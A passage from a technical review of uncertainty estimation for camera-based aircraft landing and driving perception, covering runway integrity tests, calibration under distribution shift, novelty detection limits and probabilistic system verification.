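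| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the models ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The researchers used ResNet18 for the remaining experiments. It typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel, and its average error was 0.80 pixels. These figures agree, because the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations when errors are Gaussian.

They describe the predictions as well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and suggest widening each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. In the calculation above, this would lower the false alarm rate from 4% back to 1%. They chose the 20% figure using the validation images, so it would have to be confirmed on other images.

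The values of S on the validation images closely followed the theoretical curve. This is encouraging, but the comparison is a histogram, where a difference between 1% and 4% in the tail is easy to miss.

For the fault test, the researchers started from an image in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They simulated the same mistake on all the validation images by shifting the assumed position of the far corners. The S values for the faulty cases were clearly separate from those for the normal cases. The paper gives no detection rate for a particular threshold and covers only this one kind of fault.

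The experiment also made the network's task easier than it would be in flight. The original images are about 3,000 pixels wide, and the researchers cut out small squares until one contained the whole runway, which requires knowing where the runway is. In an aircraft, a detector has to find the runway first, and the enlarged boxes of Zouzou and colleagues still cut off part of it in at least 23% of cases. The researchers also had to shrink large runways to fit the square. After the image is halved twice, an error of 0.8 pixels corresponds to 3.2 pixels in the original.

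The researchers split the images at random, so the validation set may share runways with the training set. They call for further studies with real-world images.

### Faults that fit the runway

Four measured corners can conflict with the known shape of a runway in two ways. They may not form the image of any rectangle, or they may form the image of a rectangle with the wrong ratio of length to width. For example, if the far end is placed too close, the corners still form the image of a rectangle, but one that is too short.

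How much S increases depends on the geometry. Suppose an aircraft is 1,000 m from a runway 2,000 m long and 45 m wide, and 1 m at that distance spans 2.6 pixels in the camera image. The near end of the runway is then 117 pixels wide and the far end 39. If the network places the far end 184 m too close, its predicted width is 41.5 pixels. The solver can fit the shortened runway by lowering its estimate of the aircraft's height by about 1.7 m, but this leaves a misfit of 1.3 pixels at each far corner. With standard deviations of 1 pixel, the misfit adds about 3 to S, which averages 2 without a fault, so a threshold of 9.21 would catch the error in only about 15% of images. On a runway 1,000 m long, the same error adds about 17 and would usually cause an alarm.

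The experiment's clear separation suggests that most of its images were more favourable than the first of these cases. An engineer would still want detection rates for each distance and runway length. Sharper predictions also help, because halving the standard deviations quadruples the fault's contribution to S.

An error in a near corner is harder to detect. Suppose that, in the first example, the network places one near corner 10 pixels too far out. The near end then looks 127 pixels wide, and the solver's estimate of the aircraft's position shifts about 80 m closer to the runway and about 3 m to one side. S rises by less than 1, although the corner is off by ten standard deviations. The same error in a far corner would raise S by about 49.

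Some faults leave S unchanged. If snow covers a 5 m strip along the left edge of the runway and ploughs have cleared a 5 m paved shoulder on the right, the network may find a runway of exactly the right shape, 5 m to the right of the real one. All four corners then fit perfectly, but the estimated sideways position is wrong by 5 m. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets weaker as the errors of the corners become more correlated, and that it can miss the fault completely if the correlation is perfect. Correlated errors seem likely in practice because one network finds all four corners in the same picture, with the same haze and shadows.

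Additional measurements would help with some of these faults. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain and five measurements are redundant. The solver can then no longer fit a shift of all the corners by changing its estimate of the orientation. It could still fit the error from the snow-covered strip, because that error looks exactly like a sideways movement of the aircraft.

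### Bounding the errors that pass

Bruvik and colleagues add the second function of satellite monitoring, which is to compute a protection level. This is an upper bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if the test has missed a fault. The system compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. In the opening example, the runway's edge was 15 m away. If the alert limit is set at 15 m, the aircraft may use the camera when the protection level is 11 m. When the protection level is 18 m, the system reports that it is unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

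To compute the protection level, engineers list possible faults, such as one misplaced corner, and give each a probability. They multiply each probability by the chance that, under that fault, the position error exceeds a limit ℓ while S stays below the threshold. They then add up these products and include an allowance for unlisted faults. The protection level is the smallest ℓ that keeps this total within the permitted risk.

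The list of faults is essential because if the corners could be wrong in any way, they could form a perfect runway anywhere, and the protection level would be infinite. The snow-covered strip moves all four corners together, so the bound covers it only if the engineers have included such a fault or made a large enough allowance for it. They also need to know how often each fault occurs, and a new network lacks the long failure records that satellite operators can use.

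### A second source of position

A test of shape cannot detect a runway of the right shape in the wrong place, but a second sensor might. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, propose a check for cars that compares two sensors. One network detects objects with a camera and another with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A monitor uses the car's speed and steering to compute the area that matters for safety, then checks that both networks detect the same objects there, within set tolerances. If they don't, the car switches to a safer mode.

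The researchers tried this only with a model car in a laboratory and reported no error rates. A disagreement also doesn't show which list is wrong, and the monitor gives no warning if both sensors miss the same object.

In June 2026, Airbus presented its Vision Landing Application, which also uses a camera as another, independent source of position. The company wants to bring automatic landing to airports without expensive ground equipment, including where satellite signals are unavailable. The application builds on several earlier projects, the first of which, in 2018, covered taxiing, take-off and landing by image recognition. Airbus says the application is still in the research phase and far from commercial certification, and gives no figures for its accuracy. A³, an Airbus company in California, supported the research by Valentin and colleagues.

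An independent position can reveal a fault only if it is accurate enough. If the camera's position has a standard deviation of 4.5 m and the satellite position has one of 10 m, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 11 m. The 5 m shift caused by the snow would be too small to detect reliably, but a runway misplaced by 50 m would be obvious. A more precise satellite system could also detect the 5 m shift, but it wouldn't help at the airports where Airbus wants the camera to work without satellites.

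## Whether the estimates hold when conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in operation. For example, an airline that buys a landing system tested on dry runways in daylight will eventually use it in snow, replace its camera, or encounter a type of vehicle on the runway that was not in the training images.

Every approach described so far can produce good uncertainty estimates on familiar data, but the approaches differ under distribution shift. Supporters of ensembles expect separately trained networks to disagree about unfamiliar images, which lowers their combined confidence. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee unless engineers can correct for the shift. Supporters of outside checks doubt that anything computed from a network's own features can give a reliable warning.

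The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift. The training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly, such as runways at dusk. Developers may have trained the network on simulated images because dangerous situations are rare in real recordings. Or the mixture of situations may change, so that cases the network handles badly become more common. For example, a medical imaging network trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas. Completely new objects are also a problem because they can appear even when the system operates inside its domain.

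### Corrupted images of rising severity

Much of the later research follows the design that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues used in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 altered versions of each test set, one for each combination of 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and five levels of severity. The correct labels stayed the same, so ideally a network's confidence would fall by as much as its accuracy as the pictures got worse.

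Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption became more severe. Calibration errors were fairly small and similar across methods at low severity, but differed widely at high severity. The table gives the median and upper-quartile expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
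|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.275 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble's calibration error was about two-thirds lower than the plain network's. Doubling the number of filters in plain networks did not improve their calibration, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from size alone.

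Temperature scaling falls behind because engineers choose the temperature on familiar images. Suppose a network decides whether a runway is clear or blocked. After scaling, its typical logit difference is 2.2, which gives a confidence of 90% and matches its accuracy. In fog, its accuracy drops to 60%, but the logit difference shrinks only to 1.7, so its confidence is still 85%. Engineers would have to divide the logits by a further 4.2 to lower the confidence to 60%, and they cannot find this number without foggy images.

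Better calibration also did not always mean more useful predictions. On ImageNet, Monte Carlo dropout had a much lower calibration error than the plain network but a slightly worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733), which suggests that its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The ensemble had the best score, 0.667.

Even the ensemble's calibration falls far short of what a landing requires. An ECE of 0.032 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about three percentage points on average, while the landing rule used a probability threshold of 0.1%.

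The results were worse for inputs that belonged to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then added sequences from 60 other classes. An ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

The methods' ranking was mostly stable, with some exceptions. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. In a test on advertising clicks, where the researchers replaced some input values at random, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without correction (median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097).

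### Real shifts and pretrained networks

Since 2019, developers have often started from a large network pretrained on millions of images, and researchers have learned that results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to real changes. To account for both developments, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. Four of the tasks were medical and used mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from different hospitals, photographs of the retina from different equipment and countries, and tissue samples with different stains. Some models started from random weights and others from pretrained networks, including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP.

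The pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated under shift. A separate test showed that the advantage came from pretraining, not from their larger size. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, whichever calibration method the researchers used. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained networks, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

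Temperature scaling after averaging worked better on familiar data but worse under shift. A likely reason is that averaging lowers an ensemble's confidence when its members disagree. If three networks put the probability that a runway is clear at 90%, 90% and 10%, the average is 63%. On familiar images, averaging lowers confidence more than necessary, so a temperature fitted to the average raises it again. The same temperature also raises confidence on unfamiliar images, where the lower confidence would have been useful.

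For single networks, a simple addition to temperature scaling worked best. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration images, about one for every ten. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical images, probably because no answer is correct for a texture, which raises the fitted temperature. But it often left the networks underconfident or otherwise worse calibrated on familiar images, and it made ensembles worse. Methods designed for distribution shift had no consistent advantage over this one.

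A test on satellite images gave less encouraging results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) used 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer for each of four classification tasks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. Average accuracy on clean images was 0.84.

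| Corruption | Accuracy at severity 3 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is expected. Confidence should have fallen too, but it did not. The average ECE was below 0.04 on clean images, but at the highest cloud severity it ranged from 0.32 to about 0.7 for the pretrained encoders. Overconfidence accounted for almost all of this error.

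Calibration on clean images also barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.07 at severity 3. This number is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the rankings diverged similarly for all three kinds of corruption.

Temperature scaling and ensembles could not repair the calibration. This seems to contradict Roschewitz and colleagues, who used a different kind of ensemble. Lehmann and colleagues combined five last layers that all used the same features from one unchanged encoder, which limited how much their predictions could differ. The last-layer methods in the 2019 study had the same limitation, and on CIFAR-10 they were no better than a plain network. The evidence in favour of ensembles therefore applies to ensembles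 of whole networks.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) proposes an ensemble method for large pretrained networks that uses fewer resources than a full ensemble, and compares the two on DINO and DINOv2 models. The paper still treats full ensembles as the gold standard, though it reports that the new method outperforms them in some tests.

All these studies test classification, so their rankings may not carry over to a landing camera.

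### Features the network never had to learn

According to the National Academies report, detecting new objects can fail in principle because deep networks are "lazy" and learn to represent only the aspects of an image that the training task requires. A detector can recognise an object as new only if the network represents it differently from familiar objects. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in aspects the network has not learned to represent, the detector can't recognise it as new.

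Suppose that in every training image the asphalt ends where the runway ends. The network can then locate the runway's corners from the edge of the asphalt. At a new airport, a paved strip extends 60 m in front of the runway, marked with yellow chevrons to show that aircraft must not land there. The network never had to distinguish chevrons from plain asphalt in training, so it may compute the same features as for a runway that starts 60 m earlier, and place the near corners at the wrong end of the strip with a small standard deviation.

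No detector that uses only these features can raise an alarm. Let f(x) be the features of an image x, and s the function that turns features into a novelty score. If a change v to the image leaves the features the same, then

f(x + v) = f(x), and so s(f(x + v)) = s(f(x)),

whatever function s is. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and ResNet18 reduces it to 512 features. If this reduction were linear, at least 150,016 independent directions of change would leave the features exactly the same. A real network is not linear, but it also maps many different pictures to nearly the same features.

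This is the feature collapse described earlier, and it follows from the training task. Training without labels does not solve the problem, because the network then learns features that describe how the training images vary, and none of those images contained the chevrons. Members of an ensemble may happen to learn different features, which gives the ensemble a better chance of detecting the chevrons, but training does not require any member to learn a feature that represents them.

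The argument rules out a guarantee of detection but does not show how often detectors fail. Networks usually learn more than the task requires, and ensembles detected many of the unfamiliar photographs in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Insensitivity to a feature is also often harmless. A network that locates runways works better if it ignores the colour of the hangars, which has no bearing on where the runway is. Insensitivity becomes dangerous when a feature that did not matter in training starts to matter in use.

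Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar encoders' features were for clean and corrupted pictures, on a scale where 1 means that the pictures keep the same arrangement relative to each other. Encoders pretrained on satellite images scored 0.82, and those pretrained on everyday photographs scored 0.61. The satellite encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task, but their confidence hardly changed. About 14% of their predictions combined a large change in features, high confidence and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. The researchers suggest that pretraining on satellite images rewards features that ignore disturbances such as cloud, but they present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

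Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, makes a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. He equates aleatoric uncertainty with uncertainty about data like those in training, and considers it a solved problem. He thinks epistemic uncertainty still poses fundamental difficulties. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) lists anomaly detection as part of it. Existing statistical methods could detect anomalies if a network's features separated the unknown from the known, but he thinks nobody can guarantee such features. He concludes that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, where new kinds of object keep appearing.

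Calling the problem solved is too strong, even for familiar data, if engineers need calibration for each condition or for probabilities as small as one in a thousand. The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose the training images include haze down to a visibility of 4 km, and the aircraft flies at 2 km. The extra scatter in the position is aleatoric, because thicker haze hides the runway however much data the network was trained on. But the network was never trained to predict a standard deviation for such haze, so its estimate of this uncertainty may be badly wrong.

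*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that existing discussions of the two terms are incoherent because researchers use them for more than two distinct quantities. Dietterich's point still holds if engineers restate it as a difference between familiar and unfamiliar data. They can check calibration on familiar data by counting outcomes, but they have no outcomes yet for unfamiliar data.

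### Broader pretraining

One way to answer the argument is to train on images so varied that the network learns most of the important features. Dietterich sees large pretrained vision models as a practical way forward, though not a guarantee. The results of Roschewitz and colleagues support him, especially because they include medical images, which look little like the everyday photographs used to pretrain most of the networks.

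The satellite study suggests that the kind of pretraining affects how well calibration holds up under cloud. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on everyday images were about equally well calibrated on clean pictures, with ECEs of 0.023 and 0.024. At cloud severity 3, the ECE rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. A network pretrained only on runway images may therefore not cope any better with bad weather over runways.

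Pretraining cannot cover pictures from a new kind of sensor, or objects that did not exist when someone collected the training images, such as a new type of airport vehicle. It also makes testing harder, because developers seldom know everything in a pretrained network's training images and so can't be sure that a test image is unfamiliar to the network.

### A restricted operational design domain

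Aviation engineers would more naturally restrict the conditions of use, as Daedalean did by requiring daylight and good visibility. The 2019 results support this strategy, because all the methods stayed fairly well calibrated under mild corruption. Medium-severity motion blur also did limited damage in the satellite study, where 13 of the 16 encoders kept an ECE below 0.2, although an ECE of 0.2 would still be far too high for a landing.

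The restriction works only if the system can detect when it has left its domain. The National Academies warn that the detector may itself depend on a learned component that makes errors. Suppose fog occurs on 1% of approaches and a camera-based fog detector misses it one time in 20. Then one approach in 2,000 takes place in undetected fog. If the position is dangerously wrong on a tenth of those, the risk is one in 20,000 per approach. That would be acceptable under the opening example's threshold of one in 1,000, but 50 times too high under a threshold of one in a million.

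A clock or the airport's visibility report avoids the errors of a learned detector. But neither can detect a new object inside the domain, such as a deer or a broken-down tractor on the runway on a clear day at a listed airport.

Combinations of permitted conditions can also be a problem. The training data may contain dry runways at night and wet runways by day, but no wet runways at night. Darkness and rain are both inside the domain, yet the reflections of runway lights on wet asphalt may be unlike anything in the training data. Valentin proposes testing this by withholding random combinations of features from training and measuring performance on them. He also asks whether such a combination should count as out of distribution if the network performs well on it. For a landing system, the answer affects how many unnecessary go-arounds the out-of-distribution detector causes.

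### Monitoring and recalibration in use

Engineers could instead accept that conditions will change and let the system reject doubtful predictions during operation. Rejection based on the network's own confidence fails when the network is confidently wrong. At the highest cloud severity, only 15% of the answers from the networks tested by Lehmann and colleagues were correct, but the networks remained confident on almost all pictures, so a confidence threshold would have rejected very few answers.

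Using a Gaussian process as the last layer roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. An operator would have to decide whether better estimates in rare conditions justify worse ones on ordinary flights.

Monitors that use a second sensor or the known shape of the runway can catch some of these errors, but not faults that affect both sensors or faults whose effects are consistent with that shape. There is less evidence on how well these monitors work under distribution shift than there is for ensembles.

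Monitoring also helps operators improve a system over time. The National Academies consider such continuous improvement a requirement for systems in open worlds. When operators discover a new type of vehicle, for example, they collect images of it, retrain the perception network, adapt the planner and verify the result. This protects later users but not whoever encountered the vehicle first.

Recalibration is faster than retraining. If engineers have enough labelled cases from the new conditions, they can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy and correct it. The failures of temperature scaling described above are not evidence against this, because the researchers fitted the temperature only to familiar data. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 clean images for each task and excluded corrupted ones because a real system would not have them during calibration.

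Engineers who lack recent data can fit the calibration to artificially altered images. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real change. Even a perfect correction has limited value if the predictions have become poor. A network with 15% accuracy would be calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 15%, but those confidences would not help anyone tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

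Recalibrating on recent data suits slow changes, such as an ageing camera or the arrival of winter. It does not cover sudden changes, such as volcanic ash or a new lens coating, because the recent data predate them. A calibration temperature fitted to January's landings may also make the estimates too cautious in July.

### Tests on shifts chosen afterwards

Researchers keep finding methods that hold up well under shift, but they usually know the test shifts in advance. The corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the 2019 study are public, so a developer can try several versions of a method and publish the one that does best on them. This partly fits the method to those corruptions, even if it was never trained on them. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) still used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to show that its new calibration method holds up under shift,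 and cited automated driving in bad weather as motivation. The method had a lower ECE than most of its competitors, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform in weather that the corruptions don't simulate.

A stronger test would fix the method first and choose the shift afterwards. Roschewitz and colleagues partly did this by using the same training settings on all eight tasks, arguing that engineers cannot tune a method to a shift they have not yet seen. For landing systems, an independent organisation could keep recordings from undisclosed airports, seasons and cameras. Developers would submit a finished network with its uncertainty estimates and any detectors. For each condition, the organisation would count how often the true position lay within the stated intervals and how many large errors came with an alarm. It should also report false alarms, since a system could otherwise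 pass by rejecting everything.

The test would need several unrelated kinds of shift, because the model that is best calibrated under one may not be the best under another. In the satellite study, an encoder called Swin-Tiny had an ECE of 0.09 under both cloud and motion blur at severity 3. This made it the best calibrated encoder under cloud, but it ranked only in the middle under motion blur, where the best encoder had an ECE of 0.04. The organisation would also have to replace its recordings regularly, because developers would learn from each round what to prepare for.

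If ensembles of pretrained networks stayed ahead over several such rounds, engineers would have good reason to expect them to lead in the next one, but would still need to know whether the leading method was accurate enough to land an aircraft. If the ranking changed every time, as it did between clean and cloudy satellite images, a good result in one round would be little help in predicting the next. Engineers would then have to rely more on limiting the operating conditions and on independent sensors.

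## Whether the parts' uncertainties add up to a claim about the system

Even if a landing system stays within its permitted conditions and each part's uncertainty estimate is right, engineers can derive a claim about the whole aircraft from those estimates only if the uncertainty is preserved whenever one part passes its output to the next.

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues pointed out that most research on driving software ignored uncertainty after the perception stage. They described a fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system's perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the planner acted on the mistake. They argued that even if each part meets its own tolerance, the errors can accumulate with disastrous results. A car can therefore be unsafe even if each of Amersbach and Winner's functional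 layers passes its own test. McAllister and colleagues wanted every part to accept and output probability distributions.

Their example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the vehicle's path. The perception network detects the car but misses its flashing indicator. Suppose the network gives a 30% probability that the indicator is flashing, and that oncoming cars turn 90% of the time with the indicator on and 5% of the time with it off. If the network passes on only its best guess, "not flashing", the next part computes a 5% chance of a turn. If it passes on the probabilities, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%, which is high enough to justify slowing down. Passing on only the best guess discards the network's uncertainty at the first interface, and no later part can recover it.

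McAllister and colleagues offered this as a hypothetical case and did not test it. They wanted all the parts to be Bayesian because they doubted that uncertainties from other methods, such as ensembles, could be combined meaningfully. The later benchmarks give little support to that preference, since ensembles were often better calibrated than the dropout method that McAllister and colleagues suggested as a practical choice. The next part of the system needs a distribution that matches the real errors, however the developers obtained it.

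### Carrying a variance through a function

Suppose a part computes y = g(x) from a quantity x with standard deviation σ. Over a short range, g is nearly a straight line with slope g′(x), so

Var(y) ≈ g′(x)² σ² + τ²,

where τ² is the variance of any independent error that the part adds itself. Engineers call this first-order propagation.

A landing system can estimate its distance from the apparent width of the runway. With the camera from the earlier example, a runway 45 m wide spans 117 pixels at 1,000 m, and the distance in metres is 117,000 divided by the width in pixels. Near that point, the estimated distance falls by about 8.5 m for each extra pixel of width, so a standard deviation of 1 pixel in the width becomes 8.5 m in the distance. At 5,000 m the runway spans 23.4 pixels, and the same standard deviation in the width becomes 214 m in the distance.

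With two inputs whose slopes are a and b, the formula needs the correlation ρ between their errors:

Var(y) ≈ a²σ₁² + b²σ₂² + 2abρσ₁σ₂.

Suppose the controller predicts how far left or right of the centreline the aircraft will be after another 1,000 m. It uses estimates of the current sideways position, with a standard deviation of 4.5 m, and the heading, with a standard deviation of 0.3°. A heading error of 0.3° moves the predicted point by 5.2 m. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the prediction has a standard deviation of 6.9 m. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 9.2 m, and with a correlation of −0.8 it is 3.2 m. Both inputs can be perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so testing each input separately would not reveal the difference. The interface has to include the correlation as well as the standard deviations.

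Measurement engineers face the same problem. The international guide to measurement uncertainty requires them to assess systematic effects as well as random ones, and Czarnecki and Salay modelled their proposal for perception on that guide.

First-order propagation becomes inaccurate when the function curves within the range of the errors. In haze at 5,000 m, the width might have a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 855 m for the distance, so a range of two standard deviations either side runs from 3,290 m to 6,710 m. Computing the distance directly from widths two standard deviations above and below the estimate gives 3,726 m and 7,597 m, so the aircraft could be almost 900 m farther away than the formula's upper limit.

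The formula can fail completely at a kink. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the slope at the mean is zero, so the formula gives an output with no uncertainty. But the output is actually positive 16% of the time and has a standard deviation of 0.26. A threshold in a controller, such as the one between landing and going around, causes the same problem.

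A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into many regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. First-order propagation is therefore exact as long as the whole input distribution lies in one region. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, also handle distributions that span several regions. To find the probability that the output is at most y, they integrate the input density over the inputs in each region that produce such an output, then add up the results. For networks with other activation functions, they construct one ReLU network that is never below the original and another that is never above it, which gives guaranteed bounds on this probability.

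The tests of the method used small datasets, including one of iris flower measurements, for which the network had two inputs. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method looks more suitable for a small network that takes a position and a speed than for the network that processes the picture.

An easier method is sampling, in which engineers draw perhaps 1,000 values from the distribution of x, run the next part on each, and use the spread of the results. This works even if the next part's function is curved or has kinks, but McAllister and colleagues note that it is hard to do in real time. Sampling can also miss rare events, since an event with a probability of 0.0004 would appear less than once, on average, in 1,000 samples.

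### Three parts in a chain, three frames in a row

When each part outputs a set or interval, adding the parts' failure probabilities gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one fails. Suppose a system has three parts and each part's output contains the true value 99% of the time. The probability that at least one part fails is then at most 3%, so all three are right at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. The figure is 97.03% if the failures are independent and 99% if all three parts always fail together. Assuming independence therefore gains almost nothing when a system needs every part to work, and engineers can use the safe figure of 97%. A 99.9% guarantee for the whole chain would require about 99.97% from each part.

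The addition also assumes that each part achieves its 99% on the inputs it receives inside the system. A planner tested with perfect positions may have a different failure rate when its positions come from a camera.

Correlation matters far more when parts back each other up. Suppose a detector misses an object in 2% to 5% of frames, and the car is in danger only if the detector misses it in three consecutive frames. The table shows the probability of missing the object in three given consecutive frames.

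| Relation between misses | 2% of frames missed | 5% of frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000008 | 0.000125 |
| Half of all misses followed by another | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| Fully correlated | 0.02 | 0.05 |

At a miss rate of 2%, the answer varies by a factor of 2,500, even though a single-frame test would give the same result in every row.

Misses tend to come in runs because the cause of a miss in one frame is often still present in the next. Suppose a detector misses every frame in the 1% of scenes with a low sun, and misses 1% of frames at random in the others. It then misses about 2% of frames overall, and the probability of three misses in a row is about 0.01, almost entirely because of the sun. Cubing the average rate, which treats misses as independent, would give 0.000008.

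Even a weak correlation between sensors' misses can greatly reduce the benefit of a second sensor. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of objects and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same object is 0.0001. If their misses have a correlation of only 0.1, the probability is 0.0011, eleven times as high. Correlated corner errors weaken the landing system's integrity test for a similar reason.

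### From error rates to a probability of failure

These rules leave out what the system does with each output. Missing an obstacle at 200 m may have no effect, but missing it at 20 m can cause a crash. Probabilistic verification accounts for this by combining the measured error rates with a model of the controller and the vehicle's motion.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, apply the idea to a car that should brake for a stationary obstacle. Their method has four steps:

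1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 m wide.
2. Count how often the detector reports the obstacle in each bin, and compute a confidence interval for the true rate.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate may change within a bin.
4. Join the intervals to a model of the controller and the car, and compute the lowest and highest probability of a crash that they allow.

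The confidence level in the second step follows from the addition rule. For 95% confidence that all 40 intervals are right, each needs a confidence of 99.875%. Such intervals are fairly wide. Even if the detector reports the obstacle in 500 of 500 independent images, the interval for its detection rate runs from 98.5% to 100%.

For the third step, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth logistic regression curve to the detection rate over all distances. They measure how much the curve rises or falls within a bin and extend the confidence interval by that amount at both ends. Narrow bins need a smaller extension but contain fewer images, which makes their confidence intervals wider to begin with.

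The joined model is an interval Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "interval" means that each probability is given as a range. Because states are rounded into bins, a car in one bin may move into either of two others. The model allows both moves and assumes the worse one.

A computer can then work backwards from the end. Let V(s) be the highest possible probability of a crash from state s. It is 1 if the car has hit the obstacle and 0 if it has stopped safely. For every other state,

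V(s) = max [ p × V(next state if detected) + (1 − p) × V(next state if missed) ],

where the maximum covers all detection rates p in the interval for s and all permitted next states. Taking the minimum instead gives the lower bound.

Suppose a car has three chances to detect an obstacle, and any one detection is enough to stop the car. The intervals for the three detection rates are 60% to 80%, 80% to 90% and 90% to 97%. The probability of a crash is then between 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0006 and 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008.

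The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. They first drove a car towards a parked Toyota 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and collected 181,000 detection results. They then let the braking system control the car in 500 runs that started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

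The method's bounds contained this whole range at every bin width. The bounds from a simpler model, which used the observed detection rates without confidence intervals, never did. Confidence intervals without the widening step gave bounds that contained the range only when the bins were narrow. The braking system was unsafe, but the experiment is still useful evidence because measurements of one part correctly bounded the failure rate of the whole system.

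The proof assumes that the widening is large enough. If the detection rate drops sharply at one distance and the fitted curve smooths over the drop, the bounds may be wrong. The researchers say this assumption largely held in their tests and leave the theory to later work.

The model also treats detections as independent of one another given the state, which corresponds to the first row of the table above. A detector that misses an obstacle because of its unusual colour will probably keep missing it as the car approaches, and the computed crash probability could then be far too low. The CARLA simulations were unlikely to reveal this, since every run used the same red car as the obstacle. The confidence intervals have a related weakness, because they treat all of the roughly 360 results from each approach, or eight or nine per 5 m bin, as independent.

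An engineer can fix this by adding the cause to the state, with separate detection rates for dark obstacles or a dirty lens, or by adding whether the detector missed the previous frame. Either addition creates more bins and requires more data to fill them.

### Carrying the claim to a new environment

A verified bound applies to the environment in which engineers measured the error rates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for a different environment, such as a new airport.

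They build an interval model in a similar way and use it to compute a lower bound on the probability of success, for example 90%. They then collect data in the new environment. For each state, they start by treating all error rates as equally plausible and update this with the new counts. They take the probability that the new rates lie inside the old intervals as their confidence that the model still applies. The result is a nested claim, such as "with 75% confidence, the system succeeds at least 90% of the time in the new environment".

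In their first test, a simulated agent has to move towards a target it can locate only roughly, without touching two barriers. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates of the target's position in each. In the original environment, the modelled probability of success was between 58% and 100%, and the agent succeeded in every run. The confidence applied in the model was between 65% and 78%.

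They then added a constant error to the estimates. With errors of 2.45 to 3 units, on a square 12 units wide, the success rate fell to between 50.5% and 2.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten cases. Such large changes are easy to detect. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not establish whether the model still covered them. An engineer would most need a warning in these borderline cases.

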